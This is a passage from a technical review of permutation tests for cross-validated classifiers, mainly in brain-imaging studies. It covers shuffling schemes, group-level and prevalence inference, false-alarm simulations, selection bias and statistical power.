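With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 0.19 s², compared with 0.10 s² for unrelated folds. Reshuffling in every fold removes much of the correlation, so the null distribution is too narrow. In this example, its standard deviation would be 27% too small, and a score with a true p-value of 0.07 would get p = 0.02.

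Etzel posted a small simulation with the paper and printed the p-values for its first two datasets:

| Which labels are shuffled, and when | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test, once for the dataset | 0.013 | 0.061 |
| Training only, once for the dataset | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| Training and test, anew in each fold | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Training only, anew in each fold | 0.005 | 0.028 |

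The classifier and its real score are the same in every row of a column. For the second dataset, whether the result is significant at 5% depends on the shuffling scheme.

Two simulated datasets are weak evidence, and Etzel says the demo may not represent real recordings. But the wider null distribution under dataset-wise shuffling matches her general experience and the algebra above. For data like the running example, she considers it most rigorous to shuffle both the training and test labels, once for the whole dataset. She advises against fold-wise schemes for general use. The published abstract was more cautious and left the choice to further work.

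### Restricted shuffles

All these schemes assume that any label could have gone to any scan, which is often false. A restricted permutation allows only the rearrangements that could have happened. The researcher has to work out at what level the labels could have been different and shuffle them at that level.

In a task experiment, the person does every task in every run, and the experimenter could have put the tasks in another order. Runs also differ for reasons unrelated to the task, such as scanner drift, so it makes sense to shuffle the labels within each run. *Spectrotemporal content of human auditory working memory represented in functional connectivity patterns*, a 2023 study, did this 500 times. It trained its classifier on 18 examples from three runs and tested it on the six examples in the fourth.

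Shuffling within groups changes the null hypothesis. The labels may now depend on the group, and the hypothesis is only that they are unrelated to the features inside each group. That helps with a confound such as the scanner. Suppose a study has 40 scans:

| | Patients | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 15 | 5 |
| Scanner B | 5 | 15 |

A classifier that recognises only the scanner will call everyone from scanner A a patient and everyone from scanner B healthy, and it will be right for 30 of the 40 people, or 75%. If the researcher shuffles all 40 labels, a scanner-only classifier does this well in about 4 of every 1,000 shuffles, so the result is highly significant. If the researcher shuffles within each scanner, scanner A still has 15 patients after every shuffle, so the classifier scores 75% every time and p = 1.

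The shuffled average of 75% is the accuracy a classifier can reach from scanner differences alone, so a classifier that scored 80% would have to be judged against 75%. When all the patients come from one scanner and all the healthy people from the other, only one arrangement of the labels is left and p is always 1. That result is correct, because the effects of the disease and the scanner can't be separated in such data.

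Restricting the shuffle reduces the number of possible labellings. In a study of matched pairs, where each patient has a healthy counterpart of the same age and sex, the shuffle either swaps the two labels within a pair or leaves them alone. Twenty pairs allow about a million labellings, which is plenty, but five pairs allow only 32. For most classifiers, swapping the labels in every pair gives the same score as the original labelling, so the smallest possible p is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is too high to be significant at the 5% level.

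When the data contain repeated scans of the same people, the researcher should instead shuffle diagnoses between people, as in the earlier case of 20 people with two scans each. Suppose a classifier there gives each scan the label of the most similar training scan. If a person's two scans are in different folds, the most similar scan is probably that person's other scan, and the classifier scores close to 100% by recognising individuals. Shuffling scan by scan gives scores near 50% and a tiny p-value. Shuffling whole people gives scores close to 100% in every run, because the classifier recognises people just as well under false diagnoses, so the result isn't significant. The researcher should still keep each person's scans in one fold, since otherwise the accuracy doesn't show how well the classifier would work on new people.

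### Shuffling features within each class

Ojala and Garriga's second test, which leaves the labels unchanged, has a different purpose. For the brain scans, the researcher takes the thickness of the cortex at one point and randomly shuffles the values among the 20 patients, then does the same among the 20 healthy people. Each point is shuffled separately, so each artificial patient's cortex combines measurements from many real patients.

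Shuffling each feature separately within each class keeps the differences between classes in individual features. If patients have a thinner cortex in one area, they still do after the shuffle. The shuffle destroys relationships between features within a class, such as a tendency for two areas to be thin in the same people. The null hypothesis is that the features are independent of each other within each class, and a small p-value means the pipeline does better when it can use features in combination.

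Their toy example has two small datasets, and the classifier makes no errors on either. The label-shuffling test gives p = 0.001 on both, but the within-class test gives p = 0.358 on the first and 0.001 on the second. So the classifier could do about as well on the first dataset by taking the features one at a time, but on the second it relies on combinations of features. Neither the accuracy nor the label-shuffling test shows this difference.

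This test detects a relationship between features only if the relationship helps the classifier, so features can be strongly related and still give a large p-value. Suppose two measurements follow bell curves and are each one standard deviation higher in patients. If they are independent within each class, the best classifier gets 76% right. If their correlation within each class is −0.8, it gets 94% right, and the test detects this easily because shuffling lowers accuracy to 76%. If the correlation is +0.8, the second measurement mostly repeats the first, and the best classifier gets only 70% right. Shuffling then raises accuracy to 76% by making the measurements independent within each class, so p is close to 1, even though the null hypothesis is just as false as in the −0.8 case.

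Ojala and Garriga then ran both tests on 33 public datasets. The label-shuffling test rejected its null hypothesis nearly every time, even when the gain was small. On the Breast dataset, the classifier's error was 0.26, against an average of 0.30 for shuffled labels, and p was still 0.001. People collect benchmark datasets because something in them is predictable, so their labels and features were never likely to be independent. The rejections are therefore not a fault in the test, but passing it is a low bar for such data.

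One suspicious result in that collection is the 0.00 error of Ojala and Garriga's decision tree on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ordinary classifiers get roughly 14% to 21% of these records wrong, and a standard decision tree about 15%. Ojala and Garriga list 15 features, but the original source, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), has 14. OpenML, another repository, gets 15 by counting the income label as a feature.

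The most likely explanation is that the income label was among the features the tree could use, though this is an inference from the numbers. The count of 15 alone would not prove this, since it could be a bookkeeping convention, but a perfect score on this dataset is hard to explain any other way.

The permutation test could not have revealed such a leak. Shuffling the label column leaves the copy among the features unchanged, so the copy no longer predicts the label. The error in the shuffled runs rises to about what guessing would give, which makes the real error of zero look impressive. In a sense the test would be right, because the features and the label are not independent. The within-class test wouldn't reveal the leak either. Everyone in a class has the same value of the copied label, so shuffling it within the class changes nothing. The tree would still score perfectly, and p =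 1 would look like the harmless finding that the tree doesn't use combinations of features.

### Combining participants

Decoding studies train a classifier to tell from brain recordings what a person saw or did. Most train a separate classifier for each participant because the fine pattern of activity differs from brain to brain. A study of 12 people therefore produces 12 accuracies, from which the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about people in general.

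One widely used method comes from a 2013 paper by Johannes Stelzer, Yi Chen and Robert Turner. In outline:

1. For each participant, shuffle the labels, rerun the cross-validation, and record the accuracy. Repeat this, say, 100 times.
2. Pick one of the 100 shuffled accuracies at random from each participant and average them. That is one group result under the null hypothesis.
3. Repeat step 2 many thousands of times to build the null distribution.
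4. Compare the real group average with it.

This method produces a finely graded group distribution from relatively few reruns. With 100 shuffles for each of 12 people, 1,200 reruns give 100¹² possible combinations. *Cross-modal decoding of emotional expressions in fMRI* used 100 shuffles for each participant and 100,000 random draws. (fMRI scans track blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity.) *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness* used 25 shuffles and 10,000 draws. *Non‐stimulated regions in early visual cortex* instead ran every possible shuffled labelling for each participant before drawing.

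Twenty-five shuffles per participant is on the low side. If a participant's shuffled accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 25 of them will typically be off by a point, and more draws at the group level can't correct this error. With 12 participants, the centre of the group distribution would typically be off by a fifth of the distribution's standard deviation, which is enough to turn a p-value of 0.05 into 0.03 or 0.07.

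Stelzer (2015), in *Statistical inference and multiple testing correction in MVPA*, gives the case against the alternatives. A binomial test ignores the dependence between folds. A t-test on the participants' accuracies assumes continuous values that follow a normal distribution, and accuracies are discrete and don't. The vividness study chose the shuffling method for much the same reason. (Another option is sign-flipping, which randomly reverses the sign of each participant's distance from chance.)

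Every shuffled group average comes from shuffled data in all 12 participants, so the test's null hypothesis is that no participant's data carry any information about the label. This is called the global null hypothesis, and rejecting it means that at least one participant's data do. Suppose eleven participants score exactly 50% and one scores 80%, for an average of 52.5%. With the same 5-point spread as before, averages of 12 shuffled accuracies have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so p is about 0.04 and the researcher could report a significant group effect that rests on one person.

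### Why a t-test on accuracies has the same limit

Brain imaging studies use the ordinary t-test to generalise from a sample of people to the population. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argue that the test does not do this for accuracies.

Their argument starts from the case where the t-test works. Suppose a study measures how much more active a brain area is during task A than during task B. The true difference can be positive in some people and negative in others. A natural null hypothesis is therefore that the population average is zero, which still allows people to differ. If the average is above zero and the differences are normally distributed, more than half the population has a positive difference.

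A classifier's accuracy is different because it doesn't depend on the direction of the effect. If one person's brain area is more active in task A and another's is more active in task B, a classifier trained separately on each person succeeds with both. A person's true accuracy, meaning the average over endless repetitions of the experiment, is above 50% if the recordings carry information about the task and exactly 50% if they don't. Only the measured accuracy can fall below 50%, by chance.

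If no one's true accuracy is below 50%, the average can be 50% only if everyone is at 50%. The t-test's null hypothesis is then the same as the global null hypothesis. Suppose that 10% of people have a true accuracy of 80% and everyone else is at 50%. The population average is 53%, and a large enough study will reject the null hypothesis, even though nine out of ten people show no effect.

Allefeld and colleagues checked this with simulated studies of 17 participants. When nobody had an effect, the t-test on accuracies rejected the null 5.5% of the time, so the non-normal data had little effect on the false-positive rate in this setting. They then kept the average activation difference at zero but increased the variation between people, and the test rejected more often. An ordinary t-test on activation does the opposite, because more variation between people makes a common effect harder to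 establish. In another simulation, where only some of the population had an effect, a small minority could be enough to make a significant result likely.

This criticism also applies to Stelzer's method, because replacing the t-test with shuffles avoids the t-test's assumptions about the shape of the distribution but leaves the hypothesis unchanged. *Covariance-based analysis of spindle-band EEG during declarative and non-declarative odor cueing* (June 2026) combines the two approaches. It takes the average of each participant's shuffled scores as that person's chance level, subtracts it from the real score, and runs a paired t-test on the differences. The subtraction may remove a bias in the cross-validation, but a positive average difference can still come from a few people.

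The criticism doesn't apply to classifiers of people, such as the one separating patients from healthy volunteers. Each person is one case there, and the classifier can succeed on new people only if the pattern is shared. The same is true if researchers train on some participants' task recordings and test on others'. In the simulations, this cross-participant test behaved like the ordinary t-test on activation and rejected the null hypothesis only when participants had a difference in common. It often fails on real brains, though, because software can't align them precisely enough and people may not share the fine pattern. Gilron, Rosenblatt and Koyejo (2015), in *What's in a pattern?*, compared group tests that require similar patterns across people with tests that let each person have a distinct one. On the same experimental data, the two kinds of test found brain regions that only partly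 overlapped.

### Objections to the argument

Researchers often see accuracies below chance. Allefeld and colleagues argue that most of these are noisy measurements of a true accuracy at or just above 50%. They suspect that persistently below-chance accuracy comes from a design fault, such as a confound that makes one run systematically different from another, and they say that cross-validated accuracy then no longer measures information.

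Their claim that true accuracy is never below chance requires balanced folds as well as data that come from one distribution. They define true accuracy as the expected value of the cross-validated score, and the last section gave an example with ordinary data in which that value is 0%, because leave-one-out unbalances the training classes. Their setting meets the requirement for balanced folds, because each run contains equal numbers of both conditions and the folds are whole runs. They also exempt "cross-decoding", where the classifier trains on one pair of conditions and predicts another. A pattern can reverse between the two pairs, and true accuracy can then fall below 50%.

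A classifier built to always give the opposite of the right answer would have below-chance accuracy. Allefeld and colleagues point out that its distance below chance would then measure the information, so the example doesn't affect their argument about accuracy as people actually use it.

Allefeld and colleagues accept the more practical objection that testing the global null hypothesis is legitimate. They object to how papers interpret the result, usually presenting a significant group test as a sign that the effect is typical. Researchers who study average activation abandoned that kind of inference after 1998, when Holmes and Friston introduced the group-level t-test. Allefeld and colleagues add that claims of greater sensitivity for classifiers mean little while the two methods are held to different standards.

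How much this matters depends on the effect. It is hard to believe that only a tenth of people have a basic visual response, so a significant average is probably a fair sign that the effect is common. For a subtle effect in a brain area with no established role, a significant average could plausibly come from a minority of people with strong effects, or with an artefact such as head movements that differ between tasks.

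### Testing how common an effect is

Allefeld and colleagues propose testing the prevalence of an effect, the share of the population whose recordings carry the information. Their method adapts 1999 work by Karl Friston and colleagues and uses the smallest accuracy in the sample.

Let m be the lowest of the N participants' accuracies, and let q be the probability, computed from the shuffled runs, that a participant without the effect scores m or better. If no participant has the effect, the probability that all N score m or better is qᴺ.

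Now suppose that a share g of the population has the effect. A randomly chosen person without it, who turns up with probability 1 − g, reaches m with probability q. A person with it reaches m with some unknown probability, which can't be more than 1. So the probability that everyone in the sample reaches m is at most

[(1 − g) × q + g]ᴺ

If this is below 0.05, the researcher can reject the hypothesis that the prevalence is g or lower. Using the minimum makes this possible without assuming anything about how large the effect is in the people who have it.

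Suppose that 12 people take part, and the weakest of them has an accuracy that 30% of shuffled runs would reach. This is unimpressive for one person. But for g = 0.5 the formula gives 0.65¹², or about 0.006, so the researcher can conclude that more than half the population has the effect. The calculation also runs backwards, to find the highest prevalence that the data can rule out:

g = (0.05^(1/N) − q) / (1 − q)

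In the example this lower bound is 0.68, so with 95% confidence the prevalence is between 68% and 100%.

With 12 people, the method could not show a prevalence above 0.05^(1/12), or 78%, even if every participant had a perfect score and q were zero. With four people, it could not show that the effect is present in a majority. Using a finite number of random combinations lowers the limit further. With the ten million that Allefeld and colleagues drew, the limit for 12 people was 70.1%.

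They applied the test to recordings from 12 people who looked at pictures of objects from four categories. Each participant had five runs, and swapping the labels of a pair of categories in whole runs gives 2⁵ = 32 labellings, or 16 once mirror images are merged. The smallest possible p-value for one participant is therefore 1/16 = 0.0625, so no single participant could reach significance at the 0.05 level. Across 12 participants there are 16¹² combinations, about 280 trillion, so the group test could produce much smaller p-values.

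The analysis repeated the classification for a small neighbourhood around each point of the scanned region. After correction for testing many points, it rejected the global null hypothesis at about 27% of them, against 14% for the t-test. At about half of those points, the lower bound on prevalence reached its maximum of 70.1%. In this dataset, the test that supports the stronger conclusion was also more sensitive. However, the correction assumes that a real effect occupies only a small area, and Allefeld and colleagues acknowledge that the wide spread of the effect casts doubt on it.

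The method's weakness is that it relies on the worst participant. Suppose 11 of the 12 people have perfect accuracy and the twelfth dozed off, scoring at a level that 80% of shuffled runs reach. Then even the test of the global null hypothesis gives a p-value of 0.8¹², or about 0.07, although averaging across participants would show a very strong effect. The problem gets worse as a study grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include someone in whom the effect is missing. Allefeld and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a ceiling and that it bounds the prevalence without estimating it.

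They also explain why one shouldn't demand an effect in everybody. No finite sample could establish that, and a test for a prevalence of 99% would almost never succeed. They suggest calling an effect typical if a majority of people have it, which the ordinary t-test also establishes when effects are normally distributed.

*Bayesian inference of population prevalence* estimates a different quantity, the share of people who would get a true positive result in the experiment. In the published reviews, one reviewer objects that this definition builds in one of the paper's findings, that more trials per participant improve the estimate more than extra participants do. With more trials, more people with a real effect get a significant result, so prevalence defined this way goes up. The share of people in whom the null hypothesis is false stays the same, but the data give only a lower bound on it.

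The table lists the schemes with the null hypothesis that belongs to each.

| What the researcher shuffles | What stays intact | What is rerun | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test labels only | The trained classifier and its predictions | Only the scoring | This classifier's predictions are unrelated to the labels |
| Training labels only | The test cases and their labels | Training | Labels and features are unrelated in the training set (exact only for a single fixed split) |
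| All labels, once for the dataset | Features, class sizes, the link between folds | The whole pipeline | Labels and features are independent |
| Labels anew in each fold | Features and class sizes | The whole pipeline | Intended to be the same, but the folds lose their link and the null distribution is usually too narrow |
| Labels within runs, sites or matched pairs | Differences between the groups | The whole pipeline | Labels and features are independent within each group |
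| Labels of whole participants | All of a person's recordings together | The whole pipeline | A person's label is unrelated to that person's recordings |
| Each feature separately within each class | Every single-feature difference between the classes | The whole pipeline | Features are independent of each other within each class |
| Labels within each participant, then the average over participants | Each participant's data structure | Every participant's pipeline | Nobody carries the information |
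| Labels within each participant, then the minimum over participants | Each participant's data structure | Every participant's pipeline | At most a chosen share of the population carries the information |

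## False alarms in simulated data with no effect

A significant result on real recordings could be a discovery or a false positive, because nobody knows for certain whether an effect exists. In simulations, researchers generate data in which the labels are unrelated to the features, so every significant result is a false positive. They run the whole analysis on hundreds or thousands of these random datasets and count how often p is below 0.05. If the test is valid, that should happen for at most 5% of the datasets.

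Simulating more datasets gives a more precise estimate of a test's false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, an estimate from 1,000 simulated datasets will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%, but an estimate from 40 can fall anywhere from 0% to 12.5%. Checking a permutation test this way takes a lot of computation, because each simulated dataset needs its own set of shuffled reruns.

### Why a coin-toss calculation fails

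The simplest alternative to shuffling is the binomial test, the coin-toss calculation from the last section. If the chance level is c and there are N predictions, the accuracy of a classifier that has learned nothing would have variance c(1 − c)/N. After cross-validation this is wrong, because the folds share training data. The last section gave the variance of an average over k fold scores with correlation r, which is s² × (1 + (k − 1) r) / k. Each fold contains N/k cases, so the variance s² of one fold score is c(1 − c) × k/N. Putting that into the formula gives

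variance of the accuracy = c(1 − c)/N × [1 + r(k − 1)]

The binomial test leaves out the bracket. Nolan, Vromen and colleagues (2018) derived this formula for a brain-decoding study in *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code Using Functional*. They had no theoretical value for r, so they generated 100,000 datasets of random noise, each with 120 cases and 3,053 features, and ran a linear support vector machine with ten folds. Any two training sets share 96 of their 108 cases, and the correlation between folds was 0.074. Even this small correlation raises the bracket to 1 + 0.074 × 9 = 1.67, because each fold is correlated with nine others.

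For two equally common classes, the binomial test assumes that accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.25/120), or 4.6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is √1.67 times as large, or 5.9 points. At the 5% level, the test calls any accuracy above about 57.5% significant, because that is 1.645 assumed standard deviations above 50%. But 57.5% is only 1.27 actual standard deviations above 50%, and about 10% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the test gives false alarms about twice as often as it should. A 5% false-alarm rate would require a threshold of 59.7%.

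A t-test on the ten fold scores estimates the variance from their spread, but it can't estimate r either, because the scores' average and spread aren't enough to work out s² and r separately. As Zeng, Li and colleagues explain in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, correlated scores lie closer together than independent ones, so their spread estimates s² × (1 − r) instead of s². In Nolan's example, the t-test would estimate the variance of the average as 0.93 × s²/10 when the right value is 1.67 × s²/10, so it would also reject about 10% of the time. A permutation test doesn't need an estimate of r, because the training sets overlap just as much in the shuffled runs.

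### Binomial tests and t-tests on pure noise

Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, simulated a person in a brain scanner who alternates between two tasks in blocks of 32 seconds. The simulated nerve activity was random and unrelated to the task. The simulation included the slow response of blood flow to nerve activity, so scans taken close together resembled each other.

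Because of this resemblance, the classifier's cross-validated accuracy on noise was well above 50% when the researchers assigned individual scans to the training and test sets at random. Most test scans had near neighbours in the training set with the same label. Training on some blocks and testing on others brought the typical accuracy back to 50%, but individual datasets still varied widely, and accuracies between 60% and 70% were not unusual.

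They then applied the standard tests to 1,000 such datasets, with 15 blocks of each task. A binomial test that counted the 15 test sets as 15 coin tosses never rejected the null hypothesis. Next they tested each block ten times, pairing it with a different block of the other task each time, and counted the results as 150 tosses. The average accuracy was still 50%, but the test now rejected the null hypothesis for 16% of the datasets.

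The number of test sets is a poor guide to the amount of independent evidence. If each test set is treated as a coin toss, 15 sets must give at least 12 successes (80%) for significance at 5%, and an accuracy averaged over hundreds of scans hardly ever gets that high by chance. Dividing the same recordings into 150 test sets lowers the threshold to about 57% without adding any information.

The t-test rejected the null hypothesis more than 5% of the time even without repeats, and the rate rose with each repeat. Schreiber and Krekelberg add that readers who see error bars computed across folds may do the same faulty t-test by eye. They suggest marking the 95th percentile of the null distribution on the graph to show readers how high accuracy can get on noise.

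Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, varied the cross-validation. For each setting they generated 10,000 random datasets with 100, 50 or 30 cases and counted how often each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The ranges below cover the three sample sizes.

| Cross-validation | Binomial test | Permutation test |
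|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8–10% | 4% |
| 10 folds, repeated 10 times | 7% | 5% |
| 5 folds, repeated 10 times | 4–5% | 5% |
| 2 folds, repeated 10 times | 0–1% | 5% |

Overlapping training sets widen the distribution of accuracies, which raises the binomial test's false-positive rate. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds and averaging the results narrows the distribution, which makes the binomial threshold too strict. With five folds and ten repeats, the two effects happen to cancel, so the binomial test looks correct.

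The binomial test's false-alarm rate also depends on the number of features. With leave-one-out, a support vector machine and 100 cases, the test rejected for 13% of the datasets with 40 features and 2% of those with 10,000. Leave-one-out has one fold per case, so k = 100 in the variance formula, and very small correlations between predictions have a large effect. A correlation of about 0.01 is enough to produce the 13%, and one slightly below zero would produce the 2%. A researcher is unlikely to guess such values in advance. The permutation test's rate stayed at 4% or 5% throughout, but this check used only 1,000 datasets per setting because even that required about 50 million rounds of classification.

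The problem is worse when researchers compare two models instead of comparing one with chance. In May 2026 Zeng and colleagues published simulations in which the two models were equally good by construction. They made two copies of a real dataset, independently shuffled the labels of the same share of cases in each copy, and trained the same algorithm on both with the same folds. Across 420 combinations of dataset, sample size, noise level and tuning method, a paired t-test on the fold scores gave a false positive 19% of the time. The rate rose to 77% when the ten-fold cross-validation was repeated 30 times, and approached 100% with still more repeats.

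This happens because in any one sample, one of the two copies happens to be slightly easier to learn. Every repeat measures the same chance difference, but the t-test treats each repeat as new evidence.

Zeng and colleagues also found inflated false-alarm rates for a paired permutation test. That test randomly swaps the two models' scores within each pair and, like the t-test, wrongly treats the pairs as independent.

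### Shuffling scans or windows one by one

A permutation test of a single classifier can also reject far too often if it shuffles the wrong unit. Schreiber and Krekelberg first shuffled the labels of individual scans across the whole simulated recording, and the test produced too many false positives. Neighbouring scans look alike and have the same label, so a classifier that gets one wrong usually gets the others wrong too. Because its errors come in clumps, its accuracy varies widely from one dataset to the next. Shuffling scan by scan puts neighbours in different classes and breaks up the clumps. The shuffled accuracies then lie too close to 50%, and an ordinary accuracy on the real labels looks exceptional.

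When they instead shuffled whole blocks, keeping the number of blocks per task equal, the test rejected the null hypothesis for 5% of the datasets. They call this shuffling "balanced", but it only fixes the class sizes, as ordinary label shuffling does, and is unrelated to the invalid balanced permutations described earlier.

Repeated stimuli create the same difficulty. Suppose participants see three pictures of animals and three of tools, many times each, and the brain responds differently to each picture but not to animals and tools as such. A classifier can learn to recognise the six pictures and name the class of each, and so score above 50% without any general difference between the classes. *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2018) reports that this bias grows as the subgroups (here, the pictures) differ more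 from one another, and that shuffling whole subgroups keeps the false-positive rate at the chosen level. With six pictures this leaves only 20 labellings, so a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about animals and tools needs more pictures, and more repetitions of the same six won't help.

Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured how large the error can get in health studies that record people with phones or wrist sensors. These studies often have a few dozen participants, each with one diagnosis, but divide each person's recording into many windows, such as weeks of activity, so the dataset can contain thousands of rows.

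In the simulation, each participant had 8 to 30 windows, each with 12 features. A participant's windows shared a random offset with a standard deviation of 1.0, and each window had its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. About 42% of the participants had the positive label. A regularised logistic regression predicted the label, with all of a participant's windows in the same fold. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

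Alve compared four tests on identical data. One treated every window as an independent case. Two others used the bootstrap, which redraws the data many times with replacement to see how much the score varies, and rejected if the resulting 95% interval excluded 0.5. One of these redrew windows and the other redrew participants. The fourth was a permutation test that shuffled the labels between participants, gave all of a person's windows the same new label, and reran the analysis for 99 shuffles. With no effect in the data, they rejected at these rates:

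| Test | 20 participants | 40 participants | 80 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every window independent | 70% | 77% | 80% |
| Bootstrap over windows | 68% | 77% | 80% |
| Bootstrap over participants | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Permutation between participants | 10% | 3% | 2.5% |

Most of the error in the top two rows comes from treating windows as independent. The shared offset accounts for 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 74%, of a feature's variance. With 19 windows per person, the variance of an average over all windows is therefore about 14 times what it would be with independent windows, and its standard deviation is 3.8 times what the test assumes. By this rough calculation, a two-sided test at the 5% level would reject about 60% of the time, and the overlap between training sets can explain much of the rest. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because each new person adds another 19 windows and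 the ratio of the actual to the assumed standard deviation stays the same. Average scores stayed close to 0.5 (0.477 to 0.534), so a researcher couldn't detect the problem from a typical score.

The bootstrap over participants counts people correctly but holds the fitted models' predictions fixed, so its interval ignores the variation that comes from training.

Each rate comes from only 40 to 60 simulated datasets, and Alve draws conclusions only about how the tests rank. The permutation test's 10% rate with 20 participants is 4 rejections out of 40, and a correct 5% test would reject at least that often about one time in seven. Across the three columns, the permutation test rejected 7 times in 140 (5%) and the bootstrap over participants 20 times in 140 (14%). The 70–80% rate for independent windows is so far from 5% that the small number of datasets hardly matters. The simulation used a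 linear model and normally distributed data, so the false-alarm rates would differ in other studies.

### Shuffling after part of the work is done

*Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* confirmed in simulations that, even with the right unit, the shuffled runs must repeat everything the real run did. The variance formula shows roughly the effect of a common shortcut, in which a researcher runs the cross-validation once, keeps the 120 predictions, and shuffles the labels against them. The shuffled scores behave much like coin tosses, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, while the real score still has a standard deviation of 5.9 points because the training sets overlap. The shortcut therefore has about the same 10% false-positive rate as the binomial test. Drawing new labels in every fold tends towards the same rate.

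Averaging can produce a similar mismatch. A classifier's accuracy depends partly on how the cases are randomly divided into folds. In the recordings that Nolan and colleagues collected, this variation made up 24% of the variance of the shuffled scores. If a researcher averages each shuffled run over many random divisions but scores the real labels with only one, the null distribution lacks this variation, which is still present in the real score, and the false-positive rate rises to 7–8%. If the researcher averages only the real run, the rate falls to about 3% and the test becomes less able to detect real effects. Using the same number of divisions for every run avoids both problems.

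### Choosing the model before the shuffle

Researchers often try several models and report the one that works best. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) investigated how much this exaggerates performance. They ran 124 classifier variants on gene-activity data, including copies of the data with shuffled labels. Cross-validating each variant doesn't remove the problem, because the best of 124 scores is still likely to be high partly by chance.

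The sleep apnea study in the last section corrected for its search over feature sets by repeating the search in every shuffle. To measure how much this matters, Alve simulated 40 participants with no effect and compared the selected model's score with two null distributions. One came from refitting only the winning model on shuffled labels, and the other from selecting again from all the candidates in every shuffle.

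| Candidate models | Choice made once, before shuffling | Choice repeated in every shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24% | 4% |

Refitting only the winner on shuffled labels is the same as repeating the search when there is only one candidate. With eight candidates, the winner's real score benefits from selection on the real labels, but its shuffled scores include no such selection. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores was 0.667 without the search and 0.719 with it, so leaving out the search makes the threshold about 0.05 too low.

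The 24% is both alarming and plausible. If the eight candidates were independent, the probability that at least one passed a 5% test by luck would be 34%. Models trained on the same people give partly similar results, so a somewhat lower figure makes sense. The 24% is also imprecise, because Alve ran only 25 to 30 datasets per row. Six rejections in 25 are compatible with a true rate between 9% and 45%, which is enough to conclude that the rate exceeds 5%. But the 10% for four candidates is 3 rejections in 30 and could easily be luck.

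Repeating the search also raised the average shuffled score, from 0.479 to 0.557 with eight candidates. This is odd, because choosing a model only within the training folds should leave the average score on held-out people near 0.5. Alve saw a similar rise in a real cohort and could not rule out that pooling scores across folds caused it. The search may select different kinds of model in different folds, with scores on different scales, and ranking those scores together can distort the result. The test remains valid because the real run goes through the same steps, but comparing the real score with 0.5 instead of with the shuffled scores would be misleading.

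A permutation test can repeat only the choices that the code makes. If a researcher spent months adjusting an analysis on the same participants, rerunning the final version on shuffled data doesn't repeat those adjustments. Alve proposes registering the analysis in advance or testing it on a new cohort.

### Folds built from the real labels

Researchers often stratify folds so that each contains about the same proportion of patients. Stratification uses the labels, so it is part of the pipeline and should be repeated for each permutation. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe the standard practice in neuroimaging as shuffling the labels and then dividing the data into folds again, which repeats the stratification. If the folds don't depend on the labels, such as when each fold is one scanner run, keeping them fixed is harmless.

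In an early version of an analysis of activity-sensor data from 55 people, 23 of them with depression, Alve stratified the folds by the real diagnoses and kept the same folds for every shuffle. Alve noticed the mistake because the average shuffled score was 0.471 instead of 0.5.

The cause is probably similar to that in the leave-one-out example, where the rule was always wrong. Each of the five folds holds 11 people, four or five of them with depression. After a shuffle, one fold might contain seven "depressed" people, which leaves 16 among the 44 in the training set instead of the usual 18 or 19. The model then predicts depression less readily for that fold, although it has more "depressed" people than any other. When the researcher pools the folds and ranks everyone together, the score tends to fall below 0.5. This doesn't happen with the real labels because their folds are balanced. The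 shuffled scores are therefore too low on average for a fair comparison with the real score, and p tends to be too small.

After Alve rebuilt the folds for every shuffle, the average moved closer to 0.5, but the paper reports two different sets of results. The text gives an average of 0.499 and a highest shuffled score of 0.709, while the results table gives 0.490 and 0.769. With 201 shuffles and a standard deviation of 0.105, chance alone would typically move the average by about 0.007, so either average is compatible with 0.5. The original average of 0.471 would be about four times that distance below 0.5 if the early version used a similar number of shuffles. The discrepancy therefore doesn't change the diagnosis, but it leaves unclear whether the correction raised the average by 0.019 or 0.028.

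## Missed effects in simulated data

Simulations can also measure how often a permutation test misses a real effect. Researchers generate many datasets in which the classes differ, and the share with p below 0.05 estimates the test's power. With a modest effect and the roughly 40 cases typical of many neuroimaging studies, power is well under one half, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no effect.

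### How often a small study finds a real effect

Ojala and Garriga give an approximate formula for the power of the label-shuffling test with two equally common classes. Let t be the classifier's true error rate, n the number of cases and α the significance level, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then

power = Φ( ((1 − 2t)√n + Φ⁻¹(α)) / (2√(t(1 − t))) )

The formula comes from comparing two bell curves. If the labels are random, the error rate measured on n cases varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 7.9 percentage points for 40 cases. At the 5% level, Φ⁻¹(α) is −1.645, so the test rejects when the measured error is more than 1.645 standard deviations below 50%, or below about 37%. If a classifier's true accuracy is 60%, its measured error varies around 40% with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so the test detects the effect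 only about 35% of the time.

The formula gives these rates of detection at the 5% level:

| True accuracy | 40 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 15% | 26% | 41% |
| 60% | 35% | 64% | 89% |
| 65% | 60% | 92% | over 99% |
| 70% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |

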